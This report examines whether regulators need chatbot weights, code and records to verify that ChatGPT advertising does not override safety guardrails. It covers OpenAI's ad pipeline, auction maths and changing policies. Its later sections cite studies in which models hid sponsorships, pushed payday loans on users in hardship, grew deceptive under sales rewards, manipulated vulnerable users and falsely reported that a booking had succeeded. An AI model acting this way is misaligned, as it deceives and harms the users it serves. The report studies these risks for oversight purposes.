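# Regulator access to chatbot weights and code to check that advertising does not override safety guardrails

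## What is being asked for, and why now?

Some AI chatbots now carry advertising. The best-known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began showing ads to adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had also launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

When OpenAI introduced ads to ChatGPT, its main promise was that they would not influence the answers (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI also promised to keep ads out of accounts that it believes belong to people under 18, and away from conversations about health, mental health or politics. It said that it does not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it.

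Critics hold that no outsider can check such promises. A user sees an answer with an ad beneath it, but not the program that wrote the answer, the program that picked the ad or the decisions of the people who tuned them both. Critics therefore want a regulator, or another body independent of the company, to be able to examine the chatbot's weights, its code and the company's internal records. This demand rests on two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that checking from the outside fails, and the second is that the weights, code and records contain the missing evidence in a form an inspector can use.

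### What there is to inspect

In this report, "the answer model" means the language model that writes a chatbot's replies, as distinct from the models that choose ads. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The program turns the conversation so far into numbers, combines these with the weights through a long series of calculations, and produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

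A chatbot's weights come from training, which an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as an optimisation problem, the search for weights that make the gap between predicted and actual outcomes as small as possible. After learning to predict text, a chatbot usually goes through further training in which it produces answers, some procedure scores each one, and the training program shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, may come from human raters, another model or users' behaviour, and the model gradually shifts towards whatever the reward measures. Developers save the weights at intervals, and a company that keeps these saved versions, called checkpoints, can compare its March model with its June model.

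The code includes the program that runs the weights, the training program, the filters around the model, the software that decides which model serves which user, and the ad system, meaning the models, code and auction that select, price and place advertisements. There is also the system prompt, a written instruction that the company puts in front of each conversation and that users normally do not see. An operator can change how a chatbot behaves within minutes by rewriting this prompt, without altering the weights. Operators can steer chatbots towards sponsored products. Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price once the operator gently nudged them towards it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines their experiment.

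### Guardrails and overrides

A guardrail is a rule or mechanism meant to keep a chatbot from harming its users. Guardrails lead a chatbot to direct a suicidal user to help, refuse to explain how to build a weapon, or avoid flattery that would feed a delusion. Some are built into the weights through training that makes refusal the likely response. Others are separate filters, often small models, that check the user's message or the draft reply and block it or send it elsewhere. Others exist primarily as written policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out public rules for how the company's models should behave, but OpenAI describes it as only one part of its safety strategy because model behaviour alone cannot address every risk.

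It is often unclear how a company applies its written rules to its product. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel wrote that it was unclear to her whether Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had used the document that guides its chatbot Claude in training, applied it to the model as a set of rules, or done something in between. The difference matters to an inspector because the weights don't show whether someone switched off a separate filter last week, and even a faultless policy document shows little about the weights or the filter.

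Advertising brings two further commitments. A placement guardrail restricts the ads themselves, for example by keeping them away from minors and from conversations about mental health. Answer independence is the promise that advertising does not influence the chatbot's answers. Any of these commitments can fail while the others hold. An ad for sleeping pills under a conversation about despair breaches a placement guardrail, even if the chatbot's answer was exemplary. A reply that talks up a sponsor's blender breaches answer independence but may harm nobody. If a chatbot flatters a lonely user into talking for another hour, its guardrail against harmful flattery has failed. Searching transcripts for advertising would miss this failure, because the conversation contains no ad and mentions no product.

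To say that advertising overrode a guardrail is to make a claim about causes. The system must have departed from the guardrail, and it must have done so because of advertising optimisation, which means adjusting any part of the system to raise ad revenue or a stand-in for it, such as clicks or time spent. The adjustment might touch the reward, the system prompt or the threshold of a filter. The test is a comparison with a system that never had the advertising objective and is otherwise the same. Since chatbots choose their words partly at random, the comparison has to run over many conversations:

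override effect = (rate of departures with the advertising objective) − (rate of departures without it)

A positive difference means that advertising made departures more frequent, whether or not anyone intended it. If departures rise from 2 in 100 conversations to 3 in 100, advertising accounts for about one in three of them, but a reader can't tell from a single transcript whether advertising caused that departure.

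Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his prescribed medication and has never felt better, and the chatbot congratulates him. This is a bad answer, but the transcript would look the same whatever caused it. Developers may have trained the chatbot with a reward that favours long sessions because they sell ads, or with a reward based on users' approval that was built before there were any ads. A filter could also have failed, or the chatbot could have chosen those words by chance.

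Guardrails also change for reasons unrelated to ads. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) tested chatbots twice, three months apart, with 50 prompts about European Union elections in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. It concluded that moderation can change quickly, often for the worse, and ChatGPT carried no ads at the time. Anyone who compared ChatGPT before and after ads arrived, and blamed the ads for every decline, would have blamed them for this drift too.

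It is just as easy to mistake a model's error for advertising. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) discusses users' complaints that ChatGPT had inserted ad-like suggestions about food into a conversation about travel. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce unfounded content. The engineer may well have been right, but outsiders had no good way to rule out a commercial purpose, and OpenAI could not easily prove to them that there was none.

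### Kinds of access and kinds of inspector

Black-box access lets someone only send inputs and read outputs. Every user has it, and researchers can learn a good deal from it by sending large batches of prepared prompts. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about social media posts, used this method in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*. It found that widely used models from five companies were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. It did not establish whether anyone had designed them to behave this way.

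White-box access is the ability to examine and run tests on a model's weights and internal computations. An inspector with this access can trace what happens inside the model as it composes an answer, or train a copy further and see how its behaviour changes. Outside-the-box access means access to the code, training data, experiment records and internal documents around the model. The popular phrase "weights and code" therefore covers two kinds of access, and a company can grant one without the other. Outside-the-box access includes things that a copy of the weights does not contain, such as a reward formula, a system prompt or a memo reporting that a looser filter raised ad clicks.

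It also matters who inspects the weights and code. A regulator, a paid auditor and an oversight board might all call themselves independent, but only the regulator, as a public authority, can compel a company to show something it would rather withhold. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, has used orders to seek information from chatbot companies, including how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm before and after release, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. A paid auditor is a firm or research group that the company hires, and it can see only what its contract allows. An oversight board, usually set up by the company, reviews the company's decisions independently but lacks a regulator's legal powers. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, would require such a board to have irrevocable funding and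 a clear line between its binding decisions and its advice.

### How the demand arose

Calls to inspect how platforms work are older than chatbot advertising. On 2 March 2021 Alan Rusbridger, a former newspaper editor who sat on Facebook's Oversight Board, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Freedom of expression online* (2021) inquiry. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook Oversight Board wants access to the company’s algorithm* (2021) reports that he told the committee members of the board were frustrated at only deciding whether posts stayed up or came down, and wanted to understand the algorithm that chose posts for Facebook's News Feed. He did not discuss chatbots.

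Pressure over chatbots began within days of OpenAI's January 2026 announcement. On 22 January, US Senator Markey (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warning that a business could pay a developer to train a chatbot more heavily on certain commercial content, and that users might have no way of knowing. He asked whether OpenAI had made, or intended to make, advertising agreements that would influence training, and whether it had tested or audited its chatbot's recommendations internally. He requested written answers, which OpenAI could give without providing access to its weights or code.

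*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights on 28 January, seems to be the earliest explicit call for inspection. The centre suggested that regulators could require regular independent audits of AI advertising systems, and it wanted a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and the teams that work on alignment, which means keeping a model's behaviour in line with human interests. It reasoned that users without access to the training data or the later rounds of training cannot tell whether someone has subtly tilted the answers towards a product. That argument supports outside-the-box access more than access to the weights.

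The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on the Monday the ads began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a guest essay for *The New York Times*, which DT Next reprinted in full. Hitzig had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models and guiding its early safety policies, so her view of its incentives carried some weight.

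She expected the first version of OpenAI's ads to follow the company's rules but worried that later versions might not, because the company was building a business with, in her words, "strong incentives to override its own rules". She did not call advertising immoral or accuse OpenAI of breaking its promises. She cited the precedent of Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the FTC found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control actually gave them less. She thought the stakes were higher with a chatbot, because people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, thinking it had no ulterior agenda.

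This argument from incentives gives a reason to expect erosion, but no evidence that it has occurred. If the argument is sound, a single inspection at launch would find nothing wrong and would reveal very little about whether the guardrails erode later. An inspector would have to return and compare the findings with records from earlier visits.

One reply is that chatbot companies pursued engagement before their chatbots carried ads. Hitzig's essay cites reports that OpenAI already optimised for daily active users, and she thought it likely that the company did so by making the model more flattering. This supports her general fear, since it shows that commercial pressure of any kind can lead a company to favour engagement. But it also means that flattery in an ad-funded chatbot may have nothing to do with the ads, and that only an increase over the earlier level could count as an override.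 Even if the reports are true, they don't strictly contradict OpenAI's promise about time spent, because a person who opens ChatGPT for one minute every day adds to the count of daily users but hardly at all to the hours.

OpenAI disputes how strong the incentive is. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, had earlier helped build Facebook's ad business. In an interview with Heath (2026), published two days after the ads began, she said she expected ads to remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever" and to resemble Google's system, which responds to what a person is looking for, more than Facebook's. Such ads depend less on keeping people in the product longer. Heath thought the revenue claim was worth stress-testing while the company was considering a stock market listing. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*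 also expected a listing to add to the pressure for fast growth.

Hitzig offered several remedies. Businesses that use AI for work they once paid skilled employees to do could pay a surcharge to subsidise free access for everyone else, as American telecom carriers pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. Users' data could pass to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. Or a company could keep the ads and accept binding independent oversight, with a board of outside experts and user representatives. Gizmodo doubted that a board would help because, it said, Meta had routinely ignored its own. It also cited a Forrester survey in which 83% of respondents said they would keep using the free version of ChatGPT despite the ads. That suggests the threat of users leaving will do little to enforce the promises.

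Hitzig's board would have binding authority over which conversational data the company may use for targeted ads, what counts as a material change of policy, and what users are told. It could rule on these questions of personal data and disclosure without seeing the model's weights, though it would need some way to confirm that the company obeyed. Neither Hitzig nor Markey nor the NYU centre asked for the weights. Justifying the inspection of weights and code requires a further argument that advertising could change the answer model or its guardrails, as well as the use of data, and that outside tests would miss the change.

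The advertising industry has accepted part of the premise. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for the NAI, a self-regulatory body whose members include advertising technology firms, Snyder called for a "clear and verifiable separation" between a chatbot's recommendations and paid content. He did not say who should verify this or what access they should have.

By the autumn of 2026, the AI companies were letting in some outside evaluators. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they would welcome third-party evaluators inside their companies, and a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions in response, as reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded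 assessments*. They will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These groups come at the company's invitation, and an evaluator can find that a safeguard is weak without examining whether ad revenue helped weaken it.

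## How do advertisements get into a chatbot, and what has been promised?

When a business signs up to advertise in ChatGPT, OpenAI checks whether it is legitimate. When the business uploads an ad, OpenAI checks the wording, images and linked web page. Language models and classifiers (programs that sort material into categories) do most of this checking and pass some cases to human reviewers, according to OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November. OpenAI can check an ad's placement only once there is a conversation, because an ad for a meal kit may suit a chat about recipes but not one about an eating disorder.

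### From conversation to advertisement

In October 2026 OpenAI described how its ad system handles that last stage. The steps below follow EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to keep a balcony garden alive through a hot August. The ad system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, so the system looks for ads whose embeddings are close to the conversation's. To save time, it uses an approximate index, which finds most of the near matches without checking every ad. For the balcony gardener, it might retrieve ads for watering kits, flowerpots and folding chairs.

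Next, a language model interprets the conversation and proposes candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom "orchestrator" that uses several turns of the conversation to work out what the user wants. If the gardener mentioned earlier that the balcony has no tap, such a model could favour self-watering pots over a hose. A search using only the latest message might miss that detail.

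The system then checks each candidate for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Other filters apply targeting and policy rules, keep campaigns within budget, spread their spending over time and remove duplicates. An auction, rather than the language model, picks the winner and sets the price. A final check can suppress the winning ad if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display. Otherwise, another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, and ChatGPT places the ad below its reply.

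The ad system uses more than the current conversation. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, lists the ad's text, its landing page and "context hints", in which the advertiser describes conversations where its product might be relevant. When personalisation is on, the system also uses signals from the person's wider use of ChatGPT. At launch OpenAI told users that these included past chats and interactions with ads. Advertisers do not see the conversations or these signals, and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. In *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an interview, OpenAI's Asad Awan said that because the company does not share conversations with advertisers, it has to judge for itself which ad fits.

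EconoTimes reports that OpenAI handles advertising with models, code and services separate from those that generate answers, so the answer still arrives if the ad system is slow or breaks down. This separation is a fair reason to think that a reply does not depend on which ad wins the auction to appear beneath it, although the evidence is OpenAI's description of its own system. The separation does not show how OpenAI trained the answer model, which could have been tuned with earlier sales figures in view.

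An ad also enters the conversation by design in one place. In screenshots that Snyder took in May 2026, the menu attached to an ad let the user hide it, report it, learn more about it or ask ChatGPT a question about it. When a user picks the last option, the ad has influenced the subject of the answer, so answer independence can only mean that ChatGPT gives the same assessment of the sponsor's product as it would have without the sponsorship.

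### How the auction sets a winner and a price

Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and they can also ask the system to aim for conversions, meaning actions such as a purchase or a sign-up. They set a maximum bid, and OpenAI's help page recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click. It describes the mechanism as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but gives no formula. The textbook version works like this:

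score = bid × relevance

price paid by the winner = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a furniture shop bids $4 for a click from the balcony gardener, and the system gives its ad a relevance of 0.5. A maker of watering kits bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.8. The furniture shop scores 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and the kit maker scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the kit maker wins despite its lower bid. It pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50, the lowest bid that would have matched its rival's score.

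Weighting by relevance benefits the company as well as the user. When advertisers pay per click, an ad that nobody clicks earns the company nothing, however high the bid. If relevance measures the chance of a click, the system ranks ads by the revenue it would expect from each if advertisers paid their full bids. OpenAI says its system selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes", so the score probably includes a forecast of what the user will do.

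Whoever sets the relevance scores therefore has as much power over the result as the bidders. If an engineer adjusts the model so that the furniture ad's relevance rises from 0.5 to 0.65, the ad's score becomes 2.6. The furniture shop now wins and pays 2.4 ÷ 0.65, or about $3.69, although neither business has changed its bid. The user sees a different ad and cannot tell why.

A higher bid can also win the auction for a less relevant ad. If the furniture shop had bid $5 at its original relevance, it would have scored 2.5 and won. In February OpenAI told users that when several advertisers competed, it would show the one most relevant to the chat first. On its help page for advertisers, it adds that bids count too and that the system aims to maximise "both advertiser and user value", but it does not explain how the system trades one against the other. This does not breach answer independence,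 because the auction concerns only the ad. But an inspector would have to examine the relevance model and the auction code, which are not in the answer model's weights, to tell whether revenue had begun to outweigh users' interests in the choice of ads.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published its advertising principles on 16 January 2026, along with rules for the first test. The promise about answers reads: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Besides that one and the promises about time spent, minors and sensitive topics, OpenAI made three others:

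- **Labelling:** Ads are "always separate and clearly labeled."
- **Privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers, and "we never sell your data to advertisers."
- **Control:** Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.

OpenAI presented only some of its promises as permanent. Its launch post in February named three things that "will always remain true": answers stay independent and unbiased, conversations stay private, and people keep meaningful control. The rules on minors and sensitive topics applied "during our test", and OpenAI said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Readers could have predicted then that these placement guardrails would change.

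In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, published the day after launch, the search and technology blogger John Battelle (2026) compared the pledges with OpenAI's statement that it would add formats, objectives and buying models over time, and concluded that the gap between them was very wide. He also thought the privacy pledge was more modest than it sounded, because a company can decline to sell users' data and still use it to target them personally. He was right about the wording, since the pledge keeps conversations from advertisers but the ad system has to process them to choose an ad.

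The promise about time has a similar limit. It answers a complaint about social media, where more time on the site means more ads. But OpenAI's ad business has moved towards charging advertisers for results. By the end of August, bids per click and bids optimised for outcomes accounted for most campaigns, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). AdExchanger's *At Its First Ever Cannes* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told the industry's gathering in Cannes that the company's ads should be measured by whether they help people get things done. This shift gives a company less reason to keep people chatting, but it also means that the company could tune a chatbot to produce more purchases without breaking its promise about time, and only the promise of answer independence would rule that out.

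### What changed during 2026

OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cites a Reuters report suggesting that OpenAI took in over $100 million from its US pilot in six weeks. The Next Web (2026) gives $100 million as an annualised figure, which would be less than $12 million in six weeks, and counts 600 advertisers by late March. On 31 August OpenAI reported an annualised rate of $1 billion, or roughly $83 million a month, and tens of thousands of advertisers. The number of countries with ads rose from one in February to more than 40 by the end of August and 89 by late October. According to AdExchanger, OpenAI has reportedly told investors to expect $100 billion in revenue within four years. Meta took 17 years to reach that much in annual ad revenue.

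OpenAI also opened a self-service Ads Manager in May and introduced payment per click, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Partners could help advertisers with budgets, bids and artwork, while OpenAI's system "controls all delivery decisions". OpenAI later brought in outside ad exchanges. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers use Magnite's and PubMatic's software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads.

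In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that a user can talk to after clicking an ad. Visual ads followed in October, at first for a group of US advertisers and only while ChatGPT is generating an image. According to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*, OpenAI turned on automatic changes to advertisers' ads by default that month, so its software may now alter an ad unless the advertiser opts out.

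Sponsored Agents are the hardest ad format to reconcile with OpenAI's original promises. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, but a sponsored agent gives answers on behalf of a business. In the spring, The Next Web described a conversational ad format that the advertising firm Smartly was helping to build as "a dialogue that mimics the interface" people came to ChatGPT to use. OpenAI's ad policies allow it to remove ads that imitate ChatGPT closely enough to mislead users. A label can show users who is paying for the conversation, but not whether the sponsored agent would respond to a mention of suicide as carefully as ChatGPT is supposed to.

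The rules on what businesses may advertise loosened too. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads by 12 August and had changed its rules four times since March. The November policy lets OpenAI approve US advertisers, case by case, for health insurance, hospitals, medical tests, dietary supplements and other health categories. Permitted finance ads include those for credit cards, mortgages and personal loans, but not debt settlement or credit repair. Licensed US lawyers may also advertise. Ads for political causes, dating apps, alcohol and gambling are still not allowed.

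The rules on where ads may appear changed more subtly. January's rule excluded health as a topic. In May, Snyder found a policy that excluded "mental and personal health conversations" and "emotionally reliant contexts". November's version keeps the heading about health conversations but defines them as those about a sensitive condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, or about significant mental distress in a specific person. The politics exclusion is now defined as advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or mobilisation. On a plain reading, the January rule would have kept ads away from general questions about how much sleep adults need or how a parliament passes a law, but such questions now seem eligible for ads.

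In other respects, the November policy protects users more explicitly. It rules out ads in conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, coercion, unstable housing or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, none of which were on January's short list of topics. There is a good argument for this approach, since a ban by topic blocks ads in a harmless chat about sunscreen but allows them when a lonely person is talking about cooking.

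But the newer rule is harder for an outsider to check. Deciding whether a person is vulnerable takes more judgement than seeing whether a conversation is about health, and in ChatGPT, software has to make that judgement very quickly. With the new advertisers, withholding ads when in doubt also means losing more revenue. People comparing personal loans are valuable prospects for lenders, but some of them are in serious financial hardship, and the policy is meant to protect people in that position from ads.

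OpenAI's decision to let approved lenders advertise is an announced policy change, not an override. Anyone can read the published rule, see when it changed and object to it. An override would occur if the policy still barred ads from conversations about a user's depression, but ads began to appear in them because someone had loosened a filter to win back lost clicks.

Some changes would fall between the two. The November policy says that a passing reference to an excluded subject "does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible". OpenAI could change how much counts as more than passing without changing the policy's wording. To detect this, an inspector would need the filter's past settings as well as dated copies of the rules. The dated copies are also needed because an inspector who compared the system only with the current policy would keep passing a company that loosened its policy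 every few months. Someone without access to weights or code could track the published rules by saving the page each time it changes.

### Other companies

OpenAI's promises apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that implicitly contrasted its ad-free business with OpenAI's decision to run ads, The Next Web reports. An ad-free chatbot has no ad placements to check, though its maker still has commercial reasons to keep users happy. Google was experimenting with chatbot ads in early 2026, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Axios names Google and Microsoft among the companies expected to drive growth in ads around AI search. The research firm eMarketer expects these ads to rise from 0.7% of US search advertising revenue to 13.6% in 2029. Both companies sold search ads long before they had chatbots, so an inspector could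 not assume that their ad systems are built like OpenAI's.

### Who checks the placements

In March, OpenAI said that it had seen no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. In August, it said that its measures of trust and relevance remained strong. It gave no figures in either post. Such measures could reveal that ads annoy people, but they are a poor test of whether answers are independent of advertising, because users who cannot detect bias in the answers have no reason to trust them less.

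OpenAI has turned to the advertising industry for outside checking. Its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), published on 5 October, announces new ways to understand "brand suitability" and has a section on building confidence that ads follow the company's principles. Brand suitability means that an ad appears beside content the advertiser can accept. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is developing pilots with two firms that specialise in this, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and DoubleVerify. IAS's chief executive, Lidiane Jones, said that her firm would assess how OpenAI's safeguards perform "across a broad and evolving range of scenarios" while preserving the privacy of real conversations. That sounds like a test with prepared conversations, though she did not say so.

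According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, the reports go only to a select group of advertisers for now, and IAS has not disclosed the pilot's size or start date. It also has not explained whether it receives placement data from OpenAI, runs its own code or samples conversations. DoubleVerify also measures how well the ads sell. Its Rockerbox service found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per customer gained through ChatGPT ads than its paid search benchmark. Rijo (2026), in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*, asks whether early results from the suitability pilot will come with disclosed methods.

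Brand suitability checks would help users in some cases, since neither a brand nor a user wants an ad under a conversation about self-harm. But a brand may object to profanity that doesn't bother the user who typed it, and may have little reason to care that a customer has grown dependent on a chatbot. Researchers outside the industry have begun to study ads from the users' side. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. Even a thorough brand suitability report covers only the ad and the conversation around it, and does not test whether the chatbot would have answered differently if OpenAI had no ads to sell.

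## How could the pursuit of advertising revenue weaken a guardrail?

Suppose a woman who is behind on her rent asks a chatbot how to get through the month, and a payday lender advertises on it. Payday loans are small, short-term and very expensive, and some borrowers take out one loan to repay another. A careful answer would suggest talking to her landlord and a debt adviser, and would warn her about such loans.

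The company could weaken her protection in at least five ways to raise ad revenue. It could loosen the filter that keeps ads out of sensitive conversations, put sponsored material into the answer model's prompt, add an advertising term to the reward, adjust the model's internal calculations as it writes, or launch whichever version of the model earns the most. These changes leave traces in different places, so an inspector who looked only at the weights, or only at the prompt, would miss some of them.

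### Loosening a placement filter

A placement filter might give each conversation a score from 0 to 1 for signs of financial distress and withhold ads when the score reaches a threshold. Any threshold the company sets will either let ads through to some vulnerable people or withhold them from some people who are in no difficulty.

A hypothetical example shows how revenue can affect the choice of threshold. Of 10,000 conversations about money, 500 involve serious hardship. With the threshold at 0.3, the filter withholds ads from 450 of those 500 and from 1,500 harmless conversations. When an engineer tries 0.6 instead, those numbers fall to 300 and 400. The change opens 1,250 more conversations to ads, including 150 with people in serious hardship. Any revenue report would reflect the 1,250 added conversations, but identifying the 150 would require a separate check.

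The woman would get the same careful answer as before, with an ad for a loan beneath it. The evidence would be a number in a settings file, the history of changes to that number, and the results of the test that led the company to change it. If the company instead relabelled borderline conversations as harmless and retrained the filter, the filter's weights would change and its training data would contain the new labels.

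### Putting sponsored material in the prompt

Sponsored material in a chatbot's prompt can influence its answers. OpenAI says it keeps its ad system separate from ChatGPT's answers, but other companies write their own prompts for travel and shopping assistants and could include sponsored material in them.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a prompt to nudge models towards the more expensive of two flights. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked sponsors at random so that a model's preference for an airline would not distort the results.

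Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In another test, the customer could not afford either flight, and the models still recommended the expensive one in about 31% of trials.

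Another of their tests resembles the case of the woman behind on her rent. The researchers told ten models to promote well-known payday lenders when doing so was necessary for the user's benefit, and then had a customer in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Nine of the models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of trials. The condition about the user's benefit evidently did little to restrain the other nine, even though it was worded like a guardrail.

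Claude 4.5 Opus did much worse on disclosure. When it brought up a sponsored flight the customer had not asked about, it failed to mention the sponsorship about 98% of the time. So a model that reliably protects users from one kind of commercial harm may offer almost no protection from another.

The wording of a prompt also doesn't reliably predict its effect. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. An inspector who read that prompt without running it would have thought the customer was well protected.

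A company that monitored only its model's general ability might not notice a change. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to serve ads lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

The experiments used laboratory prompts, and AI companies have since released newer models. But they show that a few sentences of instruction can shift a model's advice without retraining. The evidence would be in the saved versions of the prompt and in any product information the system added to a particular conversation.

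### Adding an advertising term to the reward

Training can build the commercial preference into the model, so that it persists under an innocent prompt. Suppose the company scores each answer during training as follows:

R = H + kA − mV

H is how helpful the answer is, A is its advertising value, and V is how badly it violates a guardrail. The company chooses k and m, which set how much A and V count. A could be expected revenue or a stand-in such as session length.

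Suppose the model can give the woman one of two answers. The neutral answer sends her to the landlord and a debt adviser, and scores H = 0.9, A = 0 and V = 0. The promotional answer recommends the sponsor's loan and hurries over its cost, and scores H = 0.7, A = 0.5 and V = 0.1. With m = 1, the rewards are:

neutral answer: R = 0.9

promotional answer: R = 0.7 + 0.5k − 0.1 = 0.6 + 0.5k

Suppose also that the trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(R/0.1). The answer with the higher reward then appears more often, but the other still appears sometimes. In theory, training produces this pattern if it raises the reward while penalising departures from the starting model, and if the starting model gave both answers equally often. The 0.1 sets how strongly the model favours the higher reward.

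| Weight on advertising value (k) | Reward, neutral answer | Reward, promotional answer | Share of promotional answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 82% |

At k = 0.3, the model would recommend the loan almost four times as often as it did without the advertising term, even though the neutral answer still earns the higher reward. An engineer who compared only the two rewards might conclude that the guardrail had held when it had already weakened.

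An inspector could not judge the system from k alone. If the company kept k at 0.3 but raised m from 1 to 2.5, the promotional share would return to 5%. If it had no advertising term but stopped penalising violations, so that k and m were both 0, the share would be 12%. The penalty also works only on violations that the scoring procedure detects. With k at 0.3 and m at 1, if the scorer missed the violation in the promotional answer and set V to 0, the share would rise to 38%.

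The formula and its settings would be in the training code and the records of each training run. Their effect would be in the weights, as a greater tendency to recommend loans, but nothing in the weights would be labelled as advertising.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when training rewards commercial success. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions of 1,024 electronics products and had them write competing sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the pitches they preferred. El and Zou trained the models on the winning pitches and, in a second method, also on predicting the customers' comments. The models then wrote pitches for 1,024 other products, and GPT-4o checked these for misrepresentation.

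El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When they trained Llama only on the winning pitches, it beat its untrained version in about 56% of contests (50% would be a tie), and misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. When they added the customers' comments, Llama won about as often, but misrepresentation rose to 2.60%, which is 14% above the untrained rate, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone.

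The results for Qwen are in some ways more worrying, because training on winning pitches hardly improved its sales but raised its rate of misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%. In a similar experiment with social media posts, where simulated readers chose the post they preferred, Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled to 4.79%. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, the only one of the ten comparisons in which harmful behaviour did not increase with either method.

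The sales gain also appeared with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the models were writing sales copy, where readers expect some exaggeration, and most of the increases in sales misrepresentation were less than one percentage point. The study is good evidence that a reward for sales can increase deception even when the instructions tell models to stay truthful. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a chatbot that gives advice.

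Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, and some gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

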